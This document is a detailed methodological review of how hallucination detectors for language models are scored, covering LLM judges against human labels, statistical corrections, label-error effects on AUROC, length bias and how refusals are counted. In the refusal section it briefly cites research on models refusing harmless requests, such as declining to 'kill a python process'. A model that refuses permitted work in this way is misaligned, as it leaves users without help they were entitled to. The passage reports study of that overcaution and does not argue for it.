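*The Illusion of Progress* also compared its two labelling methods with human labels, using 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Three volunteers, all friends or acquaintances of the researchers, labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as incorrect. Kappa among the annotators was 0.799.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | "Agreement" |
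|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

All of these figures fit a sample in which human annotators labeled 70 answers incorrect and 130 correct. GPT-4o-mini caught 67 of the 70 incorrect answers and wrongly flagged 24 correct ones, while ROUGE-L also caught 67 but wrongly flagged 100. On these counts, the "Agreement" column is Cohen's kappa, and percent agreement is 86.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 48.5% for ROUGE-L. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing hallucinations, which is the reverse of what the table shows.

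The figures don't apply to ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. GPT-4o-mini labeled about 46% of the sample incorrect, compared with more than 60% of all of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Answers on which both methods agree are probably easier to label, so both would likely do better on a random sample. The study is good evidence that the judge is better than ROUGE-L at labeling answers on which the two disagree, but poor evidence of how often the judge is wrong overall.

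Santilli and colleagues randomly sampled 150 answers from each of three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA), and paid annotators gave each answer four labels. Labels from AlignScore and from Qwen2.5-72B, prompted as a judge, agreed most with the annotators' labels as measured by kappa, followed by labels from ROUGE-L recall.

This check is limited in two ways. All 450 answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, while the paper's AUROCs cover four models. The plots in which AlignScore clearly separates correct from incorrect answers include only answers on which all four annotators agreed, so they leave out the hard cases.

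In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a comparison of five judges with human labels on the same 300 answers, counting errors in each direction. The last column of the table follows from those counts.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Incorrect answers or refusals accepted as correct | Correct answers rejected | Error in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.0% | 1 | 25 | −8.0 points |
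| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 21 | 1 | +6.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 8 | 14 | −2.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.3% | 11 | 4 | +2.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.3% | 8 | 6 | +0.7 points |

The first two judges agree with people almost equally often, but their errors go in opposite directions, so their estimates of the models' accuracy on the same 300 answers would differ by almost 15 points. Percent agreement alone would not reveal this difference.

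Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, the judge with the lowest agreement, for their main results. They argue that a strict judge can't be the reason for the low error rates they report. This argument is fair for their purpose but less so for scoring a detector, because a strict judge labels some correct answers as incorrect, and the detector is then expected to flag them. The paper reports neither how many people labelled each answer nor how well they agreed, so some of the judge's 27 disagreements could be human mistakes.

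Agreement of around 90% is good compared with other fields. Across 13 medical studies in the healthcare review, LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

A more direct check is to compute the AUROC once with human labels and once with the judge's. Ilia and Aziz (2024) did this in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* for 50 ambiguous questions, each with several acceptable answers, using older models and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The approach deserves wider use, but with more answers. If half of 50 answers are incorrect and the AUROC is 0.80, its 95% interval is ±0.12. The difference between the two AUROCs is more precise because both use the same answers.

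### Wrong references and related models

A human check can miss errors that the annotators and the judge share, most obviously when the reference answer is wrong. Santilli and colleagues forbade annotators to look things up, which is right for testing whether a judge can compare two texts. But if the reference is out of date, the annotators and the judge will both mark a true answer as incorrect, and this will count as agreement.

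To find wrong reference answers, people need to separately check some of the references against outside sources. They should choose which ones to check without looking at the detector scores. If they recheck only the answers that a detector seems to have misclassified, every correction will favour that detector.

An LLM judge can be unreliable when it has no reference answer. Chen and colleagues had a commercial language model label the TRIVIA+ answers using only the passage, and its labels were 74.9% accurate. About 35% of the answers contain hallucinations, so labeling every answer faithful would have been about 65% accurate.

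They then scored several detectors against both sets of labels. One detector, a language model prompted with three examples, had an F1 of 0.929 on the language model's labels but 0.692 on the human ones. A fine-tuned Mistral model, which was less similar to the judge, fell only from 0.708 to 0.663. Much of the first detector's high score presumably reflected agreement between two prompted models rather than accurate detection. Santilli and colleagues warn of the same problem when one model serves as both the judge and part of the detector.

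Researchers also worry that judges favour answers from their own model family. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested this with a judge from the same company as one of its four answering models. The judge understated the rate it was measuring by 4.1 points for that company's model and by 3.9 points for the others, so there was no sign of favouritism. But it made only 24 errors, too few to reveal a mild preference. Santilli and colleagues can't rule out such a preference, because their judge and the model whose answers people labelled are both from the Qwen2.5 family. Using a judge from an unrelated family is an easy precaution.

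### Correcting a rate with human labels

Researchers can also use human labels to correct figures based on the judge's labels. Suppose the judge from the table of 200 answers labels 5,000 answers, including those 200, and marks 9% of the 5,000 as incorrect. It misses 40% of incorrect answers, so the true share is probably higher.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, works backwards from the judge's error rates. Let π be the true share of incorrect answers, p the share that the judge calls incorrect, s the share of incorrect answers that it labels incorrect, and f the share of correct answers that it labels incorrect. Then

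p = πs + (1 − π)f, and so π = (p − f) / (s − f)

With p = 0.09, s = 0.60 and f = 0.011, the corrected share is 13.4%.

Accuracy measured with an LLM judge can be too high or too low if it isn't corrected for the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. The measured gap between a weak model and a strong one is therefore smaller than the true gap.

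Lee and colleagues also give a margin of error for the corrected figure. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, it is

SE² = [p(1 − p)/N + π²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/n] / (s − f)²

where N is the number of answers that the judge labelled, and m and n are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the human sample. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 7.9% to 18.9%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from having only 20 incorrect answers in the human sample, and labelling another million answers with the judge would hardly help. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten human labels per class and then collecting more from whichever class contributes more uncertainty.

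Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to reduce their noise. In a version called PPI++, the estimate is

π = h + λ(p − p_h)

where h is the share of the human sample that people called incorrect, p_h is the share of that sample that the judge called incorrect, and λ is a weight chosen to make the variance small. The judge called 7% of the sample incorrect but 9% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too few mistakes. With λ = 0.8, the estimate rises from 10% to 11.6%.

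| Method | Estimated share incorrect | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 9.0% | ±0.8 points, ignoring bias |
| 200 human labels alone | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 13.4% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 11.6% | ±3.1 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise here than the human labels alone because it doesn't use the share of incorrect answers in the random sample. However, it doesn't require the human sample to have the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the full set, so researchers can deliberately collect more of the rarer class. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased if the human sample differs from the full set.

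The Rogan-Gladen correction instead assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same in the human sample and the full set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on pairs of comments that involved AI-written reviews of scientific papers, then applied them to pairs of human reviews as well. The paper calls this assumption "plausible but untested", and the same probably applies to most uses of the correction.

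In at least one test the assumption failed badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for two judges on biology questions, separately for two answering models. For Mistral Large as judge, it was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it magnifies any mistake in the error rates about elevenfold. In one biology comparison, applying the same correction to both models led to the confident conclusion that the less accurate one was better. (Gemma 4 31B as judge also did worse on Gemma 3's answers, but so did the unrelated Mistral judge, so family preference isn't needed to explain it.)

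Fiedler therefore recommends measuring s − f for each answering model before trusting a corrected comparison. The correction is also unreliable when one class has very few human labels. In the study of recommenders, one class in the film catalogue had only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

For a test of hallucination detectors, PPI++ with a random sample of each answering model's answers labeled by people seems the safer choice. But however many answers the judge labels, the variance of the estimate can't fall below (1 − r²) times that from the human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. In the example r is 0.69, so adding the judge's labels to the 200 human labels gives at most the precision of about 384 human labels, even though the judge agrees with people 95% of the time.

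Both methods correct a rate but not the individual labels. A researcher may know that 4.3% of the answers labelled correct are actually incorrect without knowing which ones, and the effect on the AUROC depends on how the detector scored those answers.

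## How labelling errors change the AUROC

Wrong correctness labels can lower or raise a detector's measured AUROC. The direction depends on whether the labeller's errors fall mostly on answers the detector scores high, mostly on answers it scores low, or randomly across both.

### Errors unrelated to the detector score

In the simplest case, the random mix, the truly correct answers that the judge mislabels have the same spread of detector scores as the other truly correct answers, and likewise for the truly incorrect ones. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled incorrect that are really correct, and b the share of answers labelled correct that are really incorrect. The AUROC compares one answer from each labelled group, either of which may be mislabelled, so there are four kinds of pair.

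| Pair | How common | Chance that the answer labelled incorrect scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Both answers really incorrect | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Both answers really correct | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Both labels wrong | ab | 1 − A |

When both answers belong to the same true class, the detector has nothing to separate and wins half the time. When both labels are wrong, the pair is back to front, and a good detector usually loses. Multiplying across each row and adding up gives

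observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

If 200 of 1,000 answers are incorrect and the judge flips 5% of the labels at random, it mislabels 10 incorrect answers and 40 correct ones. It then labels 230 answers as incorrect, 40 of which are actually correct, so a is 40/230, or 17.4%. It labels the other 770 as correct, 10 of which are actually incorrect, so b is 10/770, or 1.3%. The factor 1 − a − b is 0.813, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 has a measured AUROC of about 0.785, and a perfect detector would reach only 0.91.

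Most of the reduction in AUROC comes from a. Correct answers are four times as common as incorrect ones here, so the same labelling error rate moves four times as many answers into the incorrect group as out of it, and that group is small to begin with. The table shows that, at the same 5% labelling error rate, the effect grows quickly as incorrect answers become rarer.

| Share of answers incorrect | a | b | A true 0.85 is measured as |
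|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.815 |
| 20% | 17.4% | 1.3% | 0.785 |
| 10% | 32.1% | 0.6% | 0.735 |
| 5% | 50.0% | 0.3% | 0.674 |

A detector can therefore seem to get worse from one model to the next merely because the newer model makes fewer mistakes.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a different formula for random errors, A(1 − 2p) + p, where p is the chance that a label flips. For the example it gives 0.815, which is correct only for the first row of the table. The two formulas agree when the classes are the same size, because a and b then both equal p. Their main text states the formula without this condition, but the derivation in their appendix mentions a "class balance assumption", meaning that one can sample from either class at will. Drawing equal numbers from the two labelled groups doesn't make the formula correct, because the groups still contain different proportions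 of mislabelled answers. A second formula in the same appendix counts the mislabelled answers in each group separately and gives 0.785.

Santilli and colleagues also derive the contamination formula in an appendix, but their notation makes the same mistake easy. They use TPR for the share of answers labelled correct that are truly correct, whereas it usually means the share of truly correct answers that are labelled correct. A reader who substitutes the rates as usually defined, 0.95 for each class, gets 0.815 again.

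Their main text also seems to contradict their appendix. The main text calls the AUROC under such errors "noisy but unbiased", while the appendix says it is biased toward 0.5. The appendix is right about the AUROC's value. "Unbiased" makes sense only for comparisons between detectors. Every detector's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so their expected order stays the same. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, prove this for any two contaminated groups, as long as a + b is below 1. This condition means that the group labelled incorrect must contain a larger share of incorrect answers than the other group.

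The proof even covers the case where a researcher has some verified mistakes and otherwise only unlabelled answers. If the mistakes are a random sample of all mistakes, and 20% of the unlabelled answers are incorrect, then a is 0 and b is 0.2. Comparing the two groups would lower an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.78 but still rank detectors correctly on average.

Random labelling errors keep detectors in the same order on average, but they make real differences between them harder to detect. In the example with 1,000 answers, a true AUROC gap of 0.05 between two detectors shrinks to 0.041, while the standard error of the detector with an AUROC of 0.85 rises slightly, from 0.018 to 0.019 by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

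Random labelling errors also lower the AUROC of good detectors more than that of bad ones, because the loss is (a + b)(A − 0.5). In the example, a detector at 0.85 loses 0.065 and one at 0.60 loses 0.019. Ilia and Aziz saw this pattern when they scored the same detectors with human labels and with labels from GPT-3.5. Their explanation is that a good detector confidently accepts plausible answers and is penalized when the judge wrongly rejects them, while a poor detector has already rejected many of those answers and so isn't penalized for them. The formula predicts the same pattern for any detector and any source of random errors. They used only 50 questions, though, so chance could account for some of the difference they found.

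In principle, one can run the formula backwards:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − a − b)

The 200 human-labelled answers in the previous section gave contamination rates of 14% and 4.3%. Correcting for these rates raises an observed AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87. But the 14% comes from only 14 answers and has a 95% interval of about 4% to 40%, so the corrected AUROC could be anywhere from 0.83 to above 1. The correction can show how much labelling errors could matter, but few studies have enough human labels to publish a corrected value. It also fails when the errors are related to the detector score.

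### Errors that follow the detector score

Suppose the judge again makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, but now every error is a long correct answer that it labels incorrect. Half of the 200 incorrect answers and half of the 800 correct ones are long, so length is unrelated to correctness. A detector that flags long answers therefore has a true AUROC of 0.5.

The group labelled incorrect now has 250 answers, of which 150 (60%) are long. The group labelled correct has 750, of which 350 (47%) are long. The measured AUROC of the length detector is 0.57, while that of a good detector that ignores length falls from 0.85 to 0.78. Because the labelling errors raise the AUROC of a useless detector and lower that of a good one, they can change how detectors rank.

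Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias. A detector usually doesn't use the labels, and the labeller doesn't use the detector scores, so labels and scores can be related only through something in the question or the answer that affects both. If the labeller wrongly accepts answers that the detector rates as likely correct, or wrongly rejects answers that it rates as likely hallucinated, the measured AUROC is too high. The opposite errors make it too low. The shared property need not be length. For instance, rare words can make a model less certain and also reduce the overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in unusual words may get both a high detector score and the label "incorrect".

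The second formula of Ielanskyi and colleagues is meant to cover errors that depend on the answer, but in the length example it gives an AUROC of 0.51, while the measured value is 0.57. The formula assumes that a mislabelled correct answer outscores a properly labelled correct answer half of the time. In this example, mislabelled answers score higher 77% of the time because they are all long.

### Answer length

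Length is the best-documented shared bias. ROUGE-L F1 penalises every extra word, and in *The Illusion of Progress*, answers longer than 100 tokens always scored below the 0.3 cut-off, whether or not they were correct.

Many detectors depend on length as well. The plainest case is the negative sequence probability, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so longer answers look less certain. Some versions of semantic entropy use the same product to weight the sampled answers. Other detectors have no obvious link to length but turn out to track it anyway. These are the correlations between detector score and length that *The Illusion of Progress* reports:

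| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| eRank | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| LogDet | −0.19 | 0.31 |

EigenScore and eRank, the two detectors with consistently high correlations, performed best on Mistral's answers with ROUGE-L labels but not with labels from an LLM judge.

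The negative values are puzzling. If Mistral's perplexity falls as its answers get longer, and ROUGE-L marks long answers incorrect, perplexity should rank the answers backwards and have an AUROC below 0.5. Yet its AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.852, and no AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.50. The researchers may have flipped the sign of any score that ranked answers backwards, or calculated the correlations on different answers from those used for the AUROCs. If they did flip signs, the length bias could raise a detector's AUROC whether its score rose or fell with length.

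The paper's most informative comparison is with detectors that use only length. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three datasets, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with judge labels. The last row shows the highest average among the six real detectors under each set of labels.

| Detector score | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
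| Length of the answer | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 | 0.692 → 0.671 | 0.865 → 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.780 → 0.680 | 0.864 → 0.645 | 0.731 → 0.721 | 0.821 → 0.713 |
| Spread of the samples' lengths | 0.711 → 0.675 | 0.556 → 0.530 | 0.755 → 0.751 | 0.634 → 0.610 |
| Best of six detectors | 0.765 → 0.760 | 0.817 → 0.712 | 0.783 → 0.784 | 0.830 → 0.732 |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting the tokens in the answer beat all six detectors in three of the four columns. With judge labels, the best detector beat every length measure in all four, though by only 0.02 for Mistral with few-shot prompts.

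The contamination formula shows that random errors can't explain the ROUGE-L results. On NQ-Open without examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L accepted far fewer of Mistral's answers than the judge did. If the judge was right, at least 34% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled incorrect were correct. With random errors at that rate, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of at most 0.83. The measured AUROCs were higher than this for length (0.934), eRank (0.925), EigenScore (0.873) and perplexity (0.852). If the contamination estimate is sound, a measured AUROC above this ceiling means that the labelling errors correlate with the detector score.

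The paper also tests the effect of repetition by duplicating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which changes their length but not their content, and recomputing the AUROC under ROUGE-L labels. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition, 0.955 with two and 0.964 with four. It rose from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA.

Repeating an answer can change its label. The answer "It was published in 1813" just passes at a cut-off of 0.3, but written twice it scores only 0.18 and becomes "incorrect". After a few repetitions, only answers that were extremely short to begin with can still pass, and a detector that tracks length will easily identify them.

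But repetition may also change the detector scores, and the paper has no matching run with judge labels to separate the two effects. The paper also doesn't name the detector, whose starting values match perplexity's on NQ-Open and TriviaQA but not on SQuAD. The test shows that padding can raise an AUROC under ROUGE-L labels, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary AUROC comes from length.

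Length can still be a legitimate signal for a detector if wrong answers really are longer. By the judge's labels, incorrect answers were longer and more varied in length. The researchers suggest that a model elaborates to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Refusals probably contribute too, since the study counted them as hallucinations and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". But if the labels also depend on length, nobody can tell how much of the AUROC reflects real detection of hallucinations.

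Santilli and colleagues found answer length less useful for detecting hallucinations than *The Illusion of Progress* did. They compared eight detectors on four models and four datasets. Token and character counts did well when the correctness labels came from overlap or embedding metrics, but came last when the labels came from an LLM judge or AlignScore. Different prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves less room for length to vary. In *The Illusion of Progress*, models were told to answer "as briefly as possible", so a long answer was a sign that something had gone wrong.

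They recommend an LLM judge, whose errors don't seem to depend on answer length, over ROUGE-L recall, which makes more errors and so leaves more room for other biases shared by the labels and the detector. Whichever labels are used, the AUROC of answer length is easy to compute on the same data, and there is little reason to use a new detector that can't beat it.

### Picking the labels that suit a detector

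Researchers who can choose among labelling methods can exploit these biases, even without meaning to. The table shows how often each of six detectors and baselines, out of the 14 that Ielanskyi and colleagues compared, placed in the top three.

| Detector score | Average over judges | Most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
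| G-NLL | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

G-NLL is the negative log-probability of the model's most likely answer, which the model builds by choosing the most likely token at each step. TokenSAR weights each token by how much it matters to the meaning. Most of the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 combinations of model and dataset. One more top-three place would then add about 6 percentage points.

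The four largest gains were all for scores based on a single answer, and three of these scores depend directly on the answer's length. G-NLL adds a penalty for every token, and a longer answer is more likely to contain a very unlikely token. A developer of G-NLL who was free to choose the labels could report a higher share than length-normalized semantic entropy achieves under the averaged judges, even though semantic entropy is well ahead when both use the same labels.

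A labelling method can also be broken in ways its name doesn't reveal. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the usual code for BLEU, another overlap metric, returns zero if either text has fewer than four words, and the code for ROUGE-2 returns zero if either has fewer than two. Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so BLEU labels depend largely on the length of the reference answer. Researchers should therefore choose their labelling method before computing any AUROC.

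### When incomplete labels favour the wrong detector

*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, October 2026) shows a shared bias unrelated to length. The paper covers systems that search a document collection before answering a question in a conversation. These systems should decline to answer when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. The detector's task here is to spot insufficient documents rather than incorrect answers, but its score is also an AUROC.

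As a shortcut, evaluators often label search results insufficient if they include none of the documents listed as relevant to the question. But these lists are incomplete. For a question about why glucose meters don't react to other sugars, the search found a passage explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The passage wasn't on the list, so evaluators using the shortcut would count a correct answer as a mistake and a refusal as correct.

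The better the search, the worse this gets. Kochergin and Konovalov tried four search methods and had the language model phi-4 read each set of retrieved documents alongside the reference answer. With the weakest method, 28% of the results that the shortcut called insufficient did contain the answer. With the strongest, 72% did. (Leaving out cases where phi-4 found only part of the answer, the figure was 90%.)

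They then compared two kinds of detector. One was a language model that read the documents and gave the probability that it could answer. The other was the search engine's own score for its top result, which involves no reading. With an official baseline search and the shortcut labels, the search score had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the language model. With labels based on the content of the documents, the best language model, Qwen3-4B, had an AUROC of 0.74, higher than that of the search score.

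The contamination formula explains most of this. Excluding partial cases, 56% of the results labelled insufficient for that search method were actually sufficient. If the results labelled sufficient are all labelled correctly, random errors should reduce an AUROC of 0.74 to about 0.61. Qwen3-4B scored about 0.61 under the shortcut labels, so the labelling errors affected its AUROC as random errors would. The search score's AUROC of 0.73 is slightly above the 0.72 that a perfect detector could reach with random errors, because the shortcut labels record whether the search found a listed document, and the search engine's confidence predicts whether it did.

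Kochergin and Konovalov counted 258 comparisons that a study of this kind might report. Switching from the shortcut to phi-4's labels changed the sign or statistical significance of 75 comparisons. Replacing phi-4 with another judge changed only the statistical significance of 25.

Qwen3-4B's answers are the best evidence that phi-4 wasn't simply too lenient. With three of the search methods, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 62% to 67% of the questions for which phi-4 found the answer in unlisted documents. Without any documents, it correctly answered 1% of the same questions. The researchers also gave the judges documents retrieved for a different conversation, which should almost never be enough to answer the question. Phi-4 accepted 4.1% of these, a second large judge accepted none, and one of the small judges accepted 31%. Anyone using an LLM judge could run a similar check by pairing answers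 with the references for other questions.

### A judge related to the detector

An LLM judge can share a detector's biases because both are the same model. If the model has learned a popular myth as fact, it may give the myth a low hallucination score as the detector and then label it correct as the judge. The AUROC doesn't reflect the detector's mistake because the label contains the same mistake.

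A few such errors can change the AUROC substantially. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 answers are incorrect and the true AUROC is 0.85. The judge labels 20 of the incorrect answers as correct and makes no other errors, so 98% of its labels are right. If the 20 are a random selection, the AUROC falls slightly, to 0.84. In the worst case, the detector rates all 20 as less likely to be hallucinations than any correct answer, and the AUROC rises to 0.95. Santilli and colleagues note that the judge's low error rate limits the damage. This is true on average, but a low error rate doesn't guarantee a small change.

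A clear reference answer reduces this risk. A detector that prompts a model to state its confidence may also share subtler biases with a judge. Santilli and colleagues mention vocabulary and writing style as possible sources but didn't test them.

If the training and test labels for a trained detector, such as a probe, come from the same labeller, learning that labeller's systematic errors raises the detector's AUROC. Santilli and colleagues trained one set of probes on labels from an LLM judge and another on ROUGE-L recall, and the probes were among the detectors whose relative performance varied most with the labels used for testing. A probe trained on one labeller's output should be tested on labels from people, or at least from an unrelated judge.

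The human-labelled sample from the previous section can show whether the judge's errors are related to the detector score. Among the answers that people called correct, the test measures how often an answer the judge rejected has a higher detector score than one it accepted. If the errors are unrelated to the score, this fraction should be close to 0.5. The same test works for the incorrect answers. Good judges make few errors, so a sample of 200 will reveal only a severe bias. It makes sense to collect extra human labels where two judges disagree, since errors are probably more common there, and to use those labels only for this check.

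### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging the AUROC over several judges and prompts. This is cheap because the judges read a short text and reply with a word or two. In the paper's experiments, the judging used fewer than 40 million tokens and cost about $40.

As mentioned in the section on labelling, the AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04 with a single judge, and using four judges halved it. The halving follows from the sampling method. Each answer was judged 14 times, giving 14 AUROCs, and random samples of these were repeatedly drawn with replacement to see how much their average varied. The standard deviation of an average of n such draws is always the original one divided by √n, so four judges must halve it and ten must cut it by about two thirds, whatever the judges are like. The useful finding is the 0.04, which shows how much a result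 can depend on the choice of judge.

The standard deviation also measures only the distance from the average of those 14 judgements, which may be far from the truth. Averaging AUROCs doesn't even remove the effect of random errors. If several judges each flip 5% of the labels in the example, each gives an AUROC of about 0.785, and the average is also about 0.785.

A majority vote on each label works better against random errors. If three judges each flip 5% of the labels independently, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the measured AUROC rises from 0.785 to 0.84, close to the true 0.85. Real judges tend to mislabel the same difficult answers, so the actual gain would be smaller. The two methods can easily be combined by reporting the AUROC from the majority vote as the main result and the separate AUROCs to show how much the judges differ.

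Neither method removes an error that all the judges make. Most of the judge settings that Ielanskyi and colleagues list use Llama models, so averaging would not remove a preference common to that family. Even a more varied panel would not remove a bias that most language models share.

Faulty reference answers are the clearest source of labelling errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious defects in most of them. One asks what kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "Wild Cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without saying which year. The full text of a third is "A Tale of Two Cities?" A fourth asks for the Canadian actor in *The Eagle Has Landed*, who is Donald Sutherland, but the list of acceptable answers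 consists of names for the Scottish county of Sutherland.

Disagreement among judges is a good way to find such questions, but only because the defects in the questions are visible. Averaging labels from more judges will not reveal a reference answer that is plausible but wrong.

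## Identifying refusals and deciding how they count

Neither "correct" nor "incorrect" fits a response like "I don't know", which doesn't answer the question but asserts nothing false. AUROC allows only two classes, so researchers have to put refusals into one of them or leave them out.

A refusal is any response that gives no answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for refusing. In a safety refusal, the model declines a request as harmful, even if it could answer. In an epistemic abstention, the model gives no answer because it lacks a sound basis for one, for example when evidence is missing. Some papers use "refusal" for both and others only for safety refusals, which makes published refusal rates hard to compare.

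A safety refusal is poor evidence of what a model knows. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding and repairing unwarranted safety refusals, gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill a python process". A model that refuses very likely knows the command, since the word "kill" triggered the refusal and the model answers once the user writes "terminate" instead.

### Borderline cases

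Most refusals are easy to recognise, but evaluators need rules for the rest. The table gives one workable set. All the examples answer the fado question except the one about the two men.

| Response | Example | Gives an answer? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "I don't know" | "I don't know which country that is." | No | Refusal |
| Safety refusal | "I can't help with that request." | No | Safety refusal |
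| Hedged guess | "Spain, I think, but I'm not sure." | Yes | Incorrect |
| Answer followed by a disclaimer | "Portugal. I can make mistakes, so please check." | Yes | Correct |
| Rejection of a premise | "Those two men never met." | Yes | Correct if the premise is false, otherwise incorrect |
| Empty or cut-off output | "Fado is a style of singing that" | No | Unusable, with its own count |

A hedged guess is still an answer, and a detector should be able to rate it. If evaluators removed all hedged guesses, the test would contain only answers that sound confident.

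Lim and colleagues have a judge prompt that helps here. It asks GPT-4o-mini for two separate yes-or-no values: whether the response expresses uncertainty or says that the question can't be answered, and whether it gives a concrete answer. "Spain, I think" gets a yes for both. "I don't know" gets a yes and a no, and a bare "I can't help with that" gets two noes. An evaluator can then set aside only the responses that contain no answer. (The researchers themselves count every response with a yes for the first value as an abstention, hedged guesses included, because they study abstention and not correctness.)

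Replies that reject a question's premise are the easiest to misclassify. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine tasks, asks models about a supposed famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born, so "they never met" is the right answer. Lim and colleagues, however, report a false rejection from a Llama model whose activations they had shifted to make it abstain. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the model replied that there was no record of any such person. The reply sounds like a refusal, and "no record" is on the researchers' list of phrases that mark an abstention, but it is false because Cleopatra had children with both men.

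Cut-off replies deserve their own count because they can be common. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) scored small open models on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and a refusal earns 0. One model, OLMo 3, hit the length limit on 11.2% of its replies. Its average score was −0.14 if those replies counted as refusals and −0.48 if they counted as wrong. Publishing both figures, as Moon does, is better than choosing one without saying so.

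Automatic filters for broken output can also remove good answers. Lim and colleagues treat an output as invalid if it has fewer than five characters or if letters and spaces make up less than 55% of its characters. These rules suit their long replies, although 14 of 100 flagged outputs turned out to be fine. On trivia questions, the same filter would reject a correct short answer such as "1813".

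### The four conventions

Once the refusals are identified, there are four ways to count them, and each fits a different question about the model's answers.

| Convention | Question it fits | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Count as incorrect | Did the user get the right answer? | *The Illusion of Progress*; Suresh and colleagues |
| Count as acceptable | Did the model assert something false? | Hajji and colleagues, on one dataset |
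| Exclude | When the model gives an answer, is it right? | Li and colleagues; Ravichander and colleagues, for their hallucination score |
| Keep as a third class | How often does the model answer correctly, answer wrongly, or refuse? | Moon |

*The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as incorrect without giving a reason. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) also count them as incorrect in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. They want to surface a factually correct response when one exists, so they separate correct responses from everything else. This makes sense for their system, which generates a second response whenever the detector flags the first, because a refusal is as good a reason to try again as a wrong answer. The argument is much weaker for a detector that warns users, because someone who has just read "I don't know" doesn't need a warning.

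Hajji and colleagues counted refusals as acceptable on a dataset of questions about things that don't exist. They labelled the responses by hand, giving 1 to an admission of not knowing the thing and 0 to made-up details. No description of a non-existent animal or company can be right, so an admission of ignorance is the best possible response.

On their other datasets they used AlignScore, which would presumably give "I don't know" a low score against the reference answer "Paris". The same response can therefore count as a success in one column of their results and a failure in another. That is defensible, since the right behaviour differs between the questions. But a dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions needs a rule for each question, because if refusals were acceptable everywhere, a model that refused everything would never be marked wrong.

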